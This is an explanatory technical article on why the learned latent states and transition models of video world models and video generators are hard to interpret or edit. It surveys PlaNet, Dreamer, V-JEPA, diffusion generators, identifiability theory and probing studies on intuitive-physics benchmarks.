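# Interpreting the implicit dynamics of video world models: why latent transition models are hard to inspect or control

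## What is a latent transition model, and where does it sit in a video generator?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, often in response to actions. Researchers train them for robots, driving and agents that play video games. Large video generators do a closely related job, since each moment of a clip has to fit the moments around it. Most of these systems make their predictions using compressed internal numbers instead of pixels. A model's latent state is the set of numbers that hold what it has inferred about a scene, and its transition model is the learned function that turns the state at one moment into the state at the next.

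A transition model learns its rules and the numbers it works on during training, so nobody has written the rules or labeled the numbers. With no equation to check, it is hard to explain a wrong prediction or to know beforehand what the model will predict. Interpretability research, the study of what trained networks compute internally, began with text and images and came to video late.

### A ball behind a screen

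A ball rolls along a floor, disappears behind a screen and comes out the other side. In the impossible version, it never comes out. Developmental psychologists have long shown scenes like these to infants, and Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) ran them through a video model from Meta in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. This example can introduce every part of a world model.

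First comes the encoder, a network that turns what the camera has recorded into the latent state $z_t$. If $o_t$ is the frame at time $t$ and $a_t$ the action taken then, the encoder computes

$$z_t = e(o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t).$$

The encoder takes the whole history of frames as input because a single frame can lack information the state needs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first writes the encoder with a single frame as its input, $z_t = e(o_t)$. But while the ball is hidden, the current frame shows only the screen, so whatever the state retains about the ball, such as that it exists or how fast it was going, has to come from earlier frames. Even when the ball is visible, one frame shows its position but not its speed.

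The result is a summary that can leave things out. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the internal state as a learned statistic of the history, which need not equal the physical state. Two histories can lead to the same reward predictions and still differ in something that matters for safety.

The transition model then moves the state forward:

$$z_{t+1} \sim p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

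The right-hand side is a probability distribution over next states, and $\sim$ means that the model samples from it. A distribution makes sense here because the ball may keep rolling or hit something behind the screen. The action $a_t$ could be a robot arm lifting the screen or a camera turning left. A model of passively watched video has no action input, so $a_t$ drops out.

A rollout is a future predicted by applying the transition model repeatedly to its own output. The model predicts $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$, then $z_{t+2}$ from $z_{t+1}$, with no new frames as input. Any error in the first step is therefore part of the input to the second.

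The last component, the decoder, turns a latent state into visible frames. It matters more for people viewing the output than for the model's own predictions. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes PlaNet, an agent that learned simulated control tasks from images. PlaNet used the decoder to provide a training signal, but not for planning. Its planner compared candidate actions by their predicted consequences, using only latent states.

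### The same ball in a physics engine

A physics engine, the software that moves objects in a video game, handles the ball with variables that a programmer has named: position, velocity, mass, friction. Control theory has the general form. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, give it as

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u), \qquad y = g(x),$$

where $x$ is the state, $\dot{x}$ its rate of change, $u$ the control input and $y$ what the sensors read. Engineers pick the variables in $x$ by hand and take $f$ from physical laws. Anyone who wants the hidden ball's speed can look it up, and anyone who wants a faster ball can overwrite the number.

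In a learned world model, a neural network replaces $f$. Its dynamics are implicit, meaning that the rules of change exist only in trained weights, with no named variables or written equations. The ball's speed may be stored in one coordinate of $z_t$, spread across hundreds, or missing because training never rewarded keeping it. The architecture doesn't determine which. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) investigates empirically whether a network trained on video still learns compact, engine-like variables that it reuses across tasks.

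Learned latent models are used despite being hard to interpret because they plan efficiently and hand-built state equations scale poorly. Wang, Chen and colleagues draw this contrast in their comparison of the two traditions, though they credit the hand-built equations with being precise and interpretable. No one has written such equations for a cluttered kitchen, for example. The two kinds of model also fail in different ways. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its training data and on how well it generalises from them. Some designs put named variables back into a learned model, which has drawbacks that a later section discusses.

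### Recurrent latent models

PlaNet shows the parts at their most distinct. Its recurrent state-space model splits the latent state in two:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad s_t \sim p(s_t \mid h_t).$$

The first part, $h_t$, is a deterministic memory that a recurrent network (one that takes its own previous output as input) updates at each step. The second part, $s_t$, is a random sample. The decoder and the reward predictor both take $(h_t, s_t)$ as input.

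Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues combined deterministic and random parts because each has a weakness on its own. A purely deterministic transition can represent only one future, and a planner can easily exploit its inaccuracies. With purely random transitions, the model has trouble retaining information over several steps, such as the position of a ball hidden behind a screen. In their experiments, good planning needed both parts.

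When frames are available, the encoder corrects $s_t$ at every step. In a rollout there are no frames, so the model samples $s_t$ from $h_t$ alone. Training connects these two modes through an objective in which one term rewards accurate frame reconstruction and another penalises the gap between the transition model's prediction and the encoder's estimate after the frame arrives.

The Dreamer agents reused this design and used the rollouts to train a policy, the part of an agent that picks actions. According to *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), the first Dreamer had continuous latent states, and the second and third had discrete ones.

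*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, a network whose elements draw on one another through attention. A tokenizer (an encoder and decoder pair) compresses each frame, and the transformer receives the past representations interleaved with the actions. It generates the next frame's representation by starting from random noise and removing the noise in four passes. The agent learned from recorded play alone to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

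This change affects how the model can be inspected. In PlaNet, the pair $(h_t, s_t)$ contains everything the model carries forward. Dreamer 4 instead keeps the past in a sequence of earlier representations and uses a small diffusion process for the transition. The line of work that popularized recurrent latent states has therefore moved closer to the design of video generators.

### Joint-embedding predictive models

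Meta's V-JEPA models predict without ever producing a picture. Garrido and colleagues describe the first version in detail. It cuts a clip of at most three seconds into patches, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep. Training hides large blocks of the video. An encoder $f$ turns the visible remainder $V_C$ into representations, and a second network, the predictor $p$, estimates the representations of the hidden part $\bar{V}_C$. The objective is to make

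$$\| p(f(V_C)) - f'(\bar{V}_C) \|_1$$

small, where $f'$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder and the bars mean the summed absolute difference. A model scored this way can ignore detail that it has no hope of predicting, such as the exact flicker of leaves, and still do well.

If the last frames are hidden instead of random blocks, the predictor forecasts the future. This makes it a kind of transition model, although its state is a grid of patch representations covering a stretch of time rather than one vector per moment. It has no decoder, so its forecast can't be viewed as video.

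V-JEPA 2 keeps the division into encoder and predictor. The basic version doesn't take actions as input. A variant, V-JEPA 2-AC, also gives the predictor a robot's actions, which makes it a transition model in the full sense of the formula above. Joseph and colleagues studied the encoder of V-JEPA 2, frozen after training. Their findings are about how the model represents motion it has already received as input, so they apply only indirectly to the predictor, which does the forecasting. The same limit applies to their findings on the encoder of VideoMAE-v2, a model trained to fill in missing pixels.

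### Video diffusion models

A video diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps until a video is left. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap set out a simple version of the arithmetic, known as flow matching. Mix a clean sample $x_1$ with noise $x_0$ in proportion $\tau$,

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\, x_1,$$

and train a network $f$ to predict the direction from noise to data, $x_1 - x_0$. To generate, begin with noise at $\tau = 0$ and repeat

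$$x_{\tau+d} = x_\tau + f(x_\tau, \tau)\,d$$

until $\tau$ reaches 1. Typical diffusion models take 64 or more such steps.

This update takes in one state and outputs the next, as a transition does, but $\tau$ is not time in the scene. In a model that generates a whole clip at once, the clip at every value of $\tau$ includes the frames before the ball goes behind the screen, while it is hidden and after it comes out, all equally noisy. Each step removes a little noise from all of them. Many generators also use bidirectional attention, in which each frame draws on all the others, so the frames in which the ball comes out can shape the earlier ones in which it goes in. These generators have no component that carries the scene from one moment to the next. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe them as "renderers" that produce a clip of fixed length in one go.

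Other generators do go forward in time. For these the same survey identifies the state with the record of frames itself, $S_t \equiv O_{1:t}$, and the transition with predicting the next frame and appending it:

$$O_{t+1} \sim P(O_{t+1} \mid O_{1:t}, A_t).$$

As the record of past frames grows, attending to it takes more compute. A fixed window prevents this, but if the ball rolled behind the screen before the window begins, no input contains it and the model loses track of it. Developers respond by compressing old frames, retrieving the relevant ones or distilling them into a running memory. Some designs, such as VideoSSM, return to a compact state that the model updates as it generates.

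In PlaNet, the hidden ball's speed must be somewhere in $(h_t, s_t)$ if it is represented anywhere. In a diffusion model, no single vector is the state. The speed could be in the activations (the numbers that the network's layers produce as it runs) for earlier frames, only at some layers and only late in denoising. Joseph and colleagues say they excluded diffusion models because of this spread over denoising steps. A text prompt makes it harder still to tell what the model represents. Wang, Chen and colleagues note that when an apple falls in a generated clip, it may be unclear whether the fall came from the model's understanding of the scene or from the wording of the prompt.

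The survey calls a state "implicit" when the frame history itself serves as the state, and "explicit" when the model compresses that history into a compact variable. PlaNet's state is explicit in this sense, but its dynamics are still implicit because the rules that update the state exist only as weights.

### Are text-to-video generators world models?

When OpenAI released its video generator Sora, since discontinued, many people called it a world simulator. The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model* reports that Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis made similar claims for Google's Veo, and that Yann LeCun, who proposed the joint-embedding design, disagrees with this view.

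*OpenWorldLib* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as one that builds internal representations from perception and has both action-conditioned simulation and long-term memory. It excludes text-to-video generation from the core tasks of world models, because a text prompt is not perception of an environment and the generator does not interact with one. Some of the researchers who proposed this definition build video generators themselves, as they work on Kling at the Chinese company Kuaishou.

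There is a serious argument for the restrictive definitions of a world model. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates a standard result from causal inference that a model trained only to predict what it has observed can pick up correlations among events without learning how things would go under a different action. For example, footage of balls rolling behind screens does not by itself establish what happens when somebody lifts a screen. But the restrictive definitions classify models more by their inputs and use than by their internals. Zeng and colleagues count interactive video generation, in which the model receives earlier frames and a user's commands, as a central world-model task, and many such systems are diffusion models too. Joseph and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires reusable internal structure that supports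 prediction, imagination or planning, and a video encoder meets it. Reading the rules of change out of the weights is much the same problem under either definition.

The distinction matters more when predictions guide machines. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give research examples: DayDreamer, which applied a learned world model to physical robots, and OccWorld, which predicts which parts of the space around a car will be occupied. Wang, Chen and colleagues discuss UniPi, in which a second model extracts actions from generated video, so the video generator becomes part of a control loop.

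### Tools and tests

Researchers have three basic ways to examine or change a model's internal state. A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to read a chosen quantity, such as the ball's speed, from the model's activations. A quantity is linearly decodable if a probe that computes only a weighted sum can read it. In an ablation, researchers remove or corrupt one component to see what the model can no longer do. In steering, they change activations while the model runs to change its predictions.

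All of these need a task on which success or failure is plain, and for physics in video the usual one is IntPhys. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, built it from computer-generated clips that test three principles:

- object permanence: objects do not pop in and out of existence;
- shape constancy: rigid objects keep their shapes;
- spatiotemporal continuity: objects move along unbroken paths and do not teleport.

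The clips come in matched sets of four. For object permanence, a scene begins with one object or two, a screen rises and falls, and the scene ends with one object or two. Combining both beginnings with both endings gives two possible clips and two impossible ones. Across the set, the possible and impossible clips are made of pixel-identical frames, so no single frame shows whether a clip is possible. The tests vary whether the violation happens in view or behind the screen, how the objects move and how many there are.

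A model under test has to give each clip a plausibility score. V-JEPA doesn't output one, so Garrido and colleagues computed a score they call surprise, which is the distance between the model's predicted representation of the next frames and the representation of the actual frames. Surprise should be higher for an impossible clip.

The scores can be graded in two ways, and chance is 50% in both. In paired scoring, the impossible clip only has to score as less plausible than its matched partner. In single-clip scoring, the scores have to separate possible from impossible clips across the whole collection, without pairing. On object permanence in the full test set, the largest V-JEPA had an error rate of 0.28% with paired scoring and 38.3% with single-clip scoring. Both results used the same model and the same surprise measure, an average over the clip.

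Results on the smaller development set show why. A violation of object permanence raised the average surprise by about 0.008 compared with the matched clip, while the average surprise of possible clips varied between scenes with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a possible clip of a busy scene can score higher than an impossible clip of another scene. Using the highest surprise in the clip instead of the average lowered the single-clip error to 19.2%, against 24% for human viewers, but raised the paired error to 4.4%. V-JEPA's headline accuracy of 98% on IntPhys comes from paired scoring, which a robot can't use because it gets one video with no matched clip.

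Ai2's *Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI* introduced InfLevel, which tests whether AI systems understand continuity, solidity and gravity, partly with real videos from an infant research laboratory. Weihs et al. (2022) found that popular vision systems of the day scored at or near chance on all three. V-JEPA later averaged 62% on the laboratory videos, but Garrido and colleagues found a clear gain over untrained networks there only for objects that appear or vanish. The solidity and gravity clips depend on an earlier video that shows, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA's window is too short to include it. Its failures on those clips are therefore as much evidence of limited memory as of a poor grasp of physics.

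Its successor, *IntPhys 2* (2025), tests solidity as well as the original three principles, and uses more complex scenes. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reported that vision models often performed at chance on IntPhys 2, while people scored nearly perfectly. A high score on the first IntPhys is therefore weak evidence of general physical competence.

The two older tests differ in the training they allow. InfLevel forbids all training on its clips, even of a linear probe, because training would measure what a model can learn rather than what it has already learned. IntPhys supplies a training set, but it contains only possible events. Training a probe to tell possible from impossible events therefore requires the labelled development clips, which Riochet and colleagues meant for choosing a plausibility score. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026)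 does this with 360 clips, 72 of which are held out for the final test. (It also labels the second and third principles continuity and solidity, which does not match the benchmark's own list.) A probe's accuracy on IntPhys therefore measures something different from a surprise score. Surprise depends on errors in the model's forecast, whereas a probe can succeed by using any difference in the activations that it finds in training, even one that does not affect the forecast.

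## Why do the coordinates of a learned state have no fixed meaning?

If a world model perfectly predicts the motion of a ball hidden behind a screen, its latent state must contain the ball's position and speed in some form. But we can't tell from the predictions which numbers in the state hold that information. Training compares predictions with what happened, and many different sets of coordinates give exactly the same predictions.

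### One ball, two coordinate systems

Take a model with encoder $e$, transition $f$ and decoder $d$, and ignore randomness for now. It predicts the next frame by applying the three in turn, written $d \circ f \circ e$, where the rightmost function comes first. Now pick any invertible map $\varphi$, meaning any recoding of the latent state that can be undone, and build a second model from it:

$$e' = \varphi \circ e, \qquad f' = \varphi \circ f \circ \varphi^{-1}, \qquad d' = d \circ \varphi^{-1}.$$

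Each recoding meets its inverse and cancels:

$$d' \circ f' \circ e' = d \circ \varphi^{-1} \circ \varphi \circ f \circ \varphi^{-1} \circ \varphi \circ e = d \circ f \circ e.$$

The same cancellation happens at every step of a rollout, with or without an action input. The two models have equal prediction error on every possible video, so more data can't distinguish them. A network's architecture and training procedure may still favour some coordinates, since some $\varphi$ are easier to learn than others, but these needn't be the coordinates a physicist would choose.

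A small example has all the trouble in it. A ball starts at position 0 and moves 2 units per step, so its state is $(0, 2)$, and the transition adds velocity to position:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (0,2) \to (2,2) \to (4,2).$$

Now recode the state so that the first coordinate is position plus velocity and the second is position minus velocity. The same motion becomes

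$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (2,-2) \to (4,0) \to (6,2), \qquad PFP^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The ball rolls at a steady speed, yet neither new coordinate stays constant.

Suppose an engineer wants to speed up the ball and adds 1 to the first new coordinate. The edited state $(3, -2)$ translates back to position 0.5 and velocity 2.5. The ball jumps forward half a unit and speeds up by half a unit per step, so three steps later it is 2 units ahead of where it would have been. To raise the velocity by 1 without changing the position, the engineer would need to add 1 to the first coordinate and subtract 1 from the second. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives a household example in which a robot should slide a cup to the left. One latent coordinate mixes the cup's position with that of a nearby knife, so a correction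 meant for the cup can shift the knife too.

Reading a quantity from these coordinates is easier than editing it. Velocity is half the difference between the two new coordinates, so a linear probe recovers it exactly. Linear probes fail when the recoding is nonlinear. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) passed the true state of a simulated cart and pole through an invertible nonlinear map, keeping the dynamics exact. Linear probes read the result poorly, while a small nonlinear probe recovered the full state. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a quantity is missing.

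What one can reasonably ask of a learned model is that some translation exists. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025) makes this a definition: a world model is physically interpretable if there is a map $v$ from latent to physical states such that

$$v(\mathrm{dyn}(z)) = \mathrm{dyn}_{\mathrm{phys}}(v(z)),$$

so that stepping forward and then translating gives the same answer as translating and then stepping forward. For the recoded ball, $v$ is $P^{-1}$. The definition is satisfied even if nobody knows $v$, and a person who wants to inspect the model has to find it. Whether trained video encoders mix variables as $P$ does is a matter for measurement, as Joseph and colleagues attempted with the direction of motion.

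### Assumptions that pin the variables down

Identifiability theory studies when training must recover the true variables, and how much ambiguity remains. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) recall from older work on separating mixed signals that, without extra assumptions, recovery is not guaranteed when observations depend nonlinearly on the true variables. Their own result concerns LeJEPA, a joint-embedding method that trains its representations towards a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve that looks the same in every direction.

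Joint-embedding models measure their error in latent space, so an arbitrary recoding would change the error, and much of the freedom in $\varphi$ disappears. Klindt and colleagues work out how much. In their idealised world the true variables $z$ are independent and Gaussian, and move by

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how similar successive moments are. Let $h(z)$ be the representation that the encoder ends up giving to true state $z$. Training minimises the average of $\|h(z') - h(z)\|^2$ while keeping $h(z)$ Gaussian. They prove that every optimum has the form $h(z) = Qz$, with $Q$ a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

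The proof splits each coordinate of $h$ into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between successive moments, these parts have correlations $\rho$, $\rho^2$, $\rho^3$ and so on, so any curvature in $h$ makes the two representations agree less. A rotation does not reduce this agreement. Dividing the matrix $P$ from the ball example by $\sqrt{2}$ gives such a rotation, so a guarantee up to rotation would still leave position and velocity mixed.

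This ambiguity may not affect planning. Klindt and colleagues also prove that when costs depend only on things a rotation preserves, such as the distance to a goal, planning in the learned coordinates gives the same actions and the same value as planning in the true ones. The ambiguity can therefore make a model harder to inspect without hurting its performance, and good performance gives developers no reason to remove it.

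Among worlds with independent variables and additive noise, only the Gaussian distribution gives this linear guarantee. In a test on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the researchers drew the joint angles as the theory requires and reached an $R^2$ of 0.95. $R^2$ is the share of variation in the true values that a readout accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. With angles from the recorded movements of a trained agent, the total $R^2$ never exceeded 0.50. Those recordings broke several assumptions at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the distribution alone, but most robot data also consist of purposeful movement.

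Known actions help in two ways. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, assume linear dynamics $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + \text{noise}$ with Gaussian states. Under their conditions the model recovers the state up to a rotation $Q$, and the learned transition has to be

$$F(y, a) = QAQ^{\top}y + QBa.$$

This is the $\varphi \circ f \circ \varphi^{-1}$ from the derivation with $\varphi = Q$, so one rotation accounts for both the state and its dynamics. A key condition is that actions vary even when the state is the same. If a car in the training data always brakes in a given situation, the data don't show what happens when it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues prove that a predictor can then have a small training error but a much larger error on alternative actions, and that the error is amplified more as actions vary less.

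*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) matches each learned coordinate to one true variable, leaving only the order of the variables and an invertible rescaling of each unknown. For a state with $d$ variables, this requires $2d+1$ actions that change the transition in sufficiently different ways, or five for the ball. In the Gaussian version, the actions must change how noisy each variable's motion is as well as where the variable goes, so pushes that differ only in strength don't qualify.

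Experiments by Liu and colleagues show that a model can contain a state without separating its variables. On one visual control task, a nonlinear readout recovered the state almost completely from an earlier joint-embedding model called PLDM, with an $R^2$ of 0.989. But when they matched PLDM's coordinates one to one with the true variables, the average correlation was only 0.485. Their own method scored higher on this matching in all four visual environments they tried.

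Both theorems about actions assume that the action is observed. Latent-action models, which Kim describes as a way to use passive video without control labels, have to infer the actions from the same footage, so neither guarantee covers them.

The method in *DSReg* needs no actions and relies instead on different variables affecting different parts of an observation. Moving the cup changes some pixels and moving the knife changes others, so a coordinate that mixes the two changes both sets. Starting from a representation known up to a rotation, Zheng and colleagues estimate how each observed number responds to each latent coordinate, then search for the rotation with the fewest nonzero responses. They prove that the ideal version of this search recovers every variable up to order and sign if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed numbers and responses don't cancel by coincidence.

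One variable's set of pixels may contain another's, so lighting that affects every pixel is not a problem by itself. Lighting and camera gain together would be a problem, since both affect every pixel. Freely moving objects are a less obvious problem, because the definition counts a pixel if a variable ever affects it. If the cup and the knife can each appear anywhere in the frame, their sets of raw pixels are identical. The reported tests all used simulated or rendered scenes.

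Other methods for recovering individual variables use interventions, paired views of a scene before and after a change, auxiliary labels, or data from several environments with different statistics. According to Zheng and colleagues, most of these methods also rely on reconstructing the observations or on an explicit probability model of them. A more modest goal is to recover only what a task needs. In *Provably Learning Task-Relevant World Representation*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues pursue this goal without interventions or assumed functional forms, and prove that unlabelled sequences are enough to determine which time steps go with which tasks.

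### What the training objective leaves out

Unlike a change of coordinates, a loss of information can't be undone. If the encoder assigns the same latent state to two situations, every later prediction is the same for both, and no recoding will separate them. For example, a mug of hot coffee and an empty mug can look identical from the side. If nobody tips a mug in the training video, distinguishing the two doesn't improve the model's predictions, but the difference matters for a robot about to pick one up near a child.

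The training objective largely determines which distinctions a learned state keeps. A reconstruction objective scores pixels, so it favours what is large and visible, and a small object may contribute little to the total. Latent prediction can discard useful information along with unpredictable detail such as flickering leaves. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) points out that the predictor can even match its targets without using its action input, because the encoder that supplies those targets has already processed the action's effects. Value-based objectives retain what bears on expected reward, so a hazard that never affected reward during training may leave no trace in the state.

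Retaining more detail doesn't always improve control, and Kim argues that reconstruction becomes a liability when limited capacity goes to details irrelevant to action. A state can also support accurate prediction of observations and still lose distinctions that affect reward.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared one model of each type on three simple simulated control tasks: DreamerV3, which reconstructs images and predicts reward; TD-MPC2, which learns from reward and value without reconstruction; and LeWM, which predicts its own representations. They ran each model's latent state forward under recorded actions and compared it with the encoding of the observations that followed. None of the models tracked the environment faithfully. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards even though their latent rollouts were inaccurate after a few steps, perhaps because their learned controllers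 compensated for the faulty dynamics. The test actions were random, so part of the error may come from states that a trained controller rarely visits. Probes generally recovered positions more accurately than velocities, and velocities were hardest to recover when the models learned from images.

Other variables can be harder to read than velocity. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) reports that when LeWM was trained by forward prediction alone, probes could hardly read the rotation of a robot's gripper about its vertical axis. Their estimates had a correlation of at most 0.11 with the true angle. Adding the robot's physical state to the training raised the correlation to 0.98.

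*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most controlled study of this problem. It introduces POKEWORLD, a two-dimensional simulation in which a robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and contact stiffness change between episodes while its appearance stays the same. Drag can be inferred from how fast a gliding object slows down, mass from how much speed a push gives it, and stiffness mainly from the force the finger measures on contact. The researchers trained joint-embedding models that differed in which sensors they took as input and which they had to predict, then tried to recover the three quantities with linear probes. All the models also predicted their own future representations.

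| Inputs | Extra prediction targets | Mass ($R^2$) | Drag ($R^2$) | Stiffness ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Vision, finger motion, touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Vision | Finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Vision | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Vision | Finger motion, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Vision, finger motion, touch | Finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

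Stiffness could not be read from the state of a model that received touch but never had to predict it. A model that had no touch input but had to predict touch from vision reached 0.43. The full sensor record did contain information about stiffness, since a network trained directly to estimate stiffness from it reached 0.78. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to the squared error, which a hidden quantity can lower only if it changes the expected outcome. Stiffness hardly affects the object's path, so it does little to improve predictions of future images, but it strongly affects the peak force.

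The same reasoning applies to how far ahead a model predicts. Velocity has little effect on the next frame but a large effect on the sixteenth. In one vision-only setting, adding predictions four and sixteen steps ahead raised the readout of velocity from 0.30 to 0.64. For stiffness, the choice of sensor targets mattered more than switching from latent prediction to pixel reconstruction. In single training runs, the stiffness readout from a pixel-reconstructing model was 0.57 when it also predicted touch and −0.01 when it had only vision.

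The result was clearer in real robot recordings. When an untrained network received force as an input, a probe could read force from its representations with a score of 0.91 on new tasks. After the network was trained to predict only its own representations, the probe could no longer read force, and its score fell to −0.16. When the prediction targets included force, the score was 0.88. However, the models had only about five million parameters, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that larger visual models may retain more by default.

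How accurately a probe can read a quantity from a learned state may not show whether the model uses that quantity correctly in its forecasts. In POKEWORLD, one model's predicted glides shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate, although a linear probe read drag much less accurately than the sensor data allowed. Another model was trained with extra targets that made drag almost perfectly readable on the same glides, yet it predicted longer glides when drag was higher. The extra targets also raised the readout of mass from 0.10 to 0.48 without reducing the error in the predicted effect of a push.

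To test whether the representation was at fault, the researchers froze the model and trained new output layers on the same examples of pushes. Layers that learned to predict future representations had an error of 0.34, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 means predicting no effect. Layers that learned the difference a push makes had an error of 0.19. Giving the first kind of layer the true mass, drag and stiffness barely reduced its error.

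## What has been found inside video encoders?

Many six-month-olds are surprised when a board hides a glass of water and then appears to pass through it, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). V-JEPA's surprise scores apply the same idea. To find out what the model's ability depends on, Garrido and colleagues varied the training footage, the prediction task and the size of the network. The scores changed, but every V-JEPA model stayed significantly above chance, including one with 115 million parameters and one trained on a single week of unique video. Models that predict pixels, and language models that accept video, scored closer to chance.

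V-JEPA might have learned compact variables for things like speed and direction, which it reuses whenever a task needs them, as a physics engine does. Or it might have learned many separate computations, each good for one kind of judgement and spread over many units. Cognitive scientists have a similar dispute about how people understand physics. A surprise score can't show which of these V-JEPA learned, because both kinds of network could produce the same score, so Joseph and colleagues looked at the activations.

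### One probe for each layer

A video encoder is a stack of layers, each of which takes the activations of the layer before and computes new ones. The large version of V-JEPA 2 has 24 layers. It divides a 16-frame clip into 1,568 patches (14 by 14 across the picture, at eight moments of two frames each), and every layer produces 1,024 numbers for each patch. Joseph and colleagues froze the network, averaged each layer's activations over all the patches, and trained a separate linear probe on the result:

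$$f(h_\ell) = W h_\ell + b,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the averaged vector at layer $\ell$. They scored each probe on clips held out of its training.

On IntPhys, probes on the first layers barely beat chance (50%). Accuracy jumps to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, peaks shortly afterwards, and then declines towards the output. Joseph and colleagues call this band of layers the physics emergence zone. The jump comes at the same depth for object permanence, shape constancy and spatiotemporal continuity. It appears in V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE-v2, but smaller VideoMAE-v2 models do not show it reliably, so training on video does not guarantee it.

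The information is in the pixels from the start, but a weighted sum suddenly becomes much better at reading it at the transition. Joseph and colleagues made their wording more precise, from physical variables being "accessible" at the transition in the February 2026 abstract to "linearly accessible" in the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, which Meta listed in July. One of their experiments shows why "linearly" matters. They trained a new V-JEPA 2 predictor on the output of each encoder layer in turn and measured surprise on IntPhys. The middle layers gave the best results, ahead of the final ones, but even the first layer did well, although a linear probe can read almost nothing there. The new predictor probably learned to do the missing computation itself.

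Two other groups have since looked for the same pattern. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) report in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that the large V-JEPA 2 shows the peak at intermediate depth, and that video generators show a similar one. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) found a less clear pattern in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* They probed models on IntPhys 2 at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the layers, and counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips scored as more plausible than both impossible ones. Random scores would meet this criterion one time in six. With small nonlinear probes on V-JEPA 2, they got 16% at a quarter of the depth, which is chance, and 54% at three quarters.

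That matches what Joseph and colleagues found in the early layers. The evidence for a decline towards the output is weaker. When Punzo and colleagues used linear probes on IntPhys 2, the last layer scored highest of the four they probed for both V-JEPA 2 (38.6%) and VideoMAE-v2 (51.0%). Their test set had only 51 scenes, so a single scene moves the score by about two percentage points. They also had no probe between a quarter and a half of the depth, so they could not have located a jump at one third.

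They also found that the answer depends on the kind of probe. Their other test, Minimal Video Pairs, uses pairs of similar clips with opposite correct answers, and a model has to get both right. On V-JEPA 2, linear probes got 47.9% of pairs right, small nonlinear probes 86.3%, and probes that could attend to individual patches 94.4%. When the researchers retrained the attention-based probes on shuffled labels, their scores fell towards chance, so the probe's power alone doesn't explain the high scores. Still, a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of averaged activations, can't recover much of the network's information about plausibility in these clips.

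The highest IntPhys 2 score that Punzo and colleagues report is 73.9%, from an attention-based probe on VideoMAE, a pixel-predicting model. In earlier work by Garrido and colleagues, pixel-predicting models did poorly when judged by surprise. The two studies used different benchmarks and models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a model's activations can contain information about plausibility that barely shows in its prediction errors.

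### Speed early, direction late

Each IntPhys label applies to a whole clip, so a probe that predicts it correctly doesn't reveal which physical quantities the prediction depends on. To study these quantities one at a time, Joseph and colleagues made clips of a single ball rolling on a frictionless floor, seen from directly above. The main set has 392 clips, each two thirds of a second long, covering every combination of eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. In another 280 clips, the ball starts from rest and accelerates. For direction, the probes predicted the sine and cosine of the angle instead of the angle, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but very different numbers.

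Speed and acceleration were readable from the early layers onwards. Direction became readable only at the physics emergence zone.

This is less abrupt than it sounds, because early layers already contain some information about direction. That information is fragmented and tied to particular places in the picture, so a probe on the averaged activations can combine the fragments and do moderately well, but no single patch is enough. Between layers 7 and 8 of the 24-layer model (counting from zero), probes on individual patches start to work, and a probe trained on balls in one half of the picture starts to work in the other half. The later layers represent upward motion, for example, in the same way wherever the ball is.

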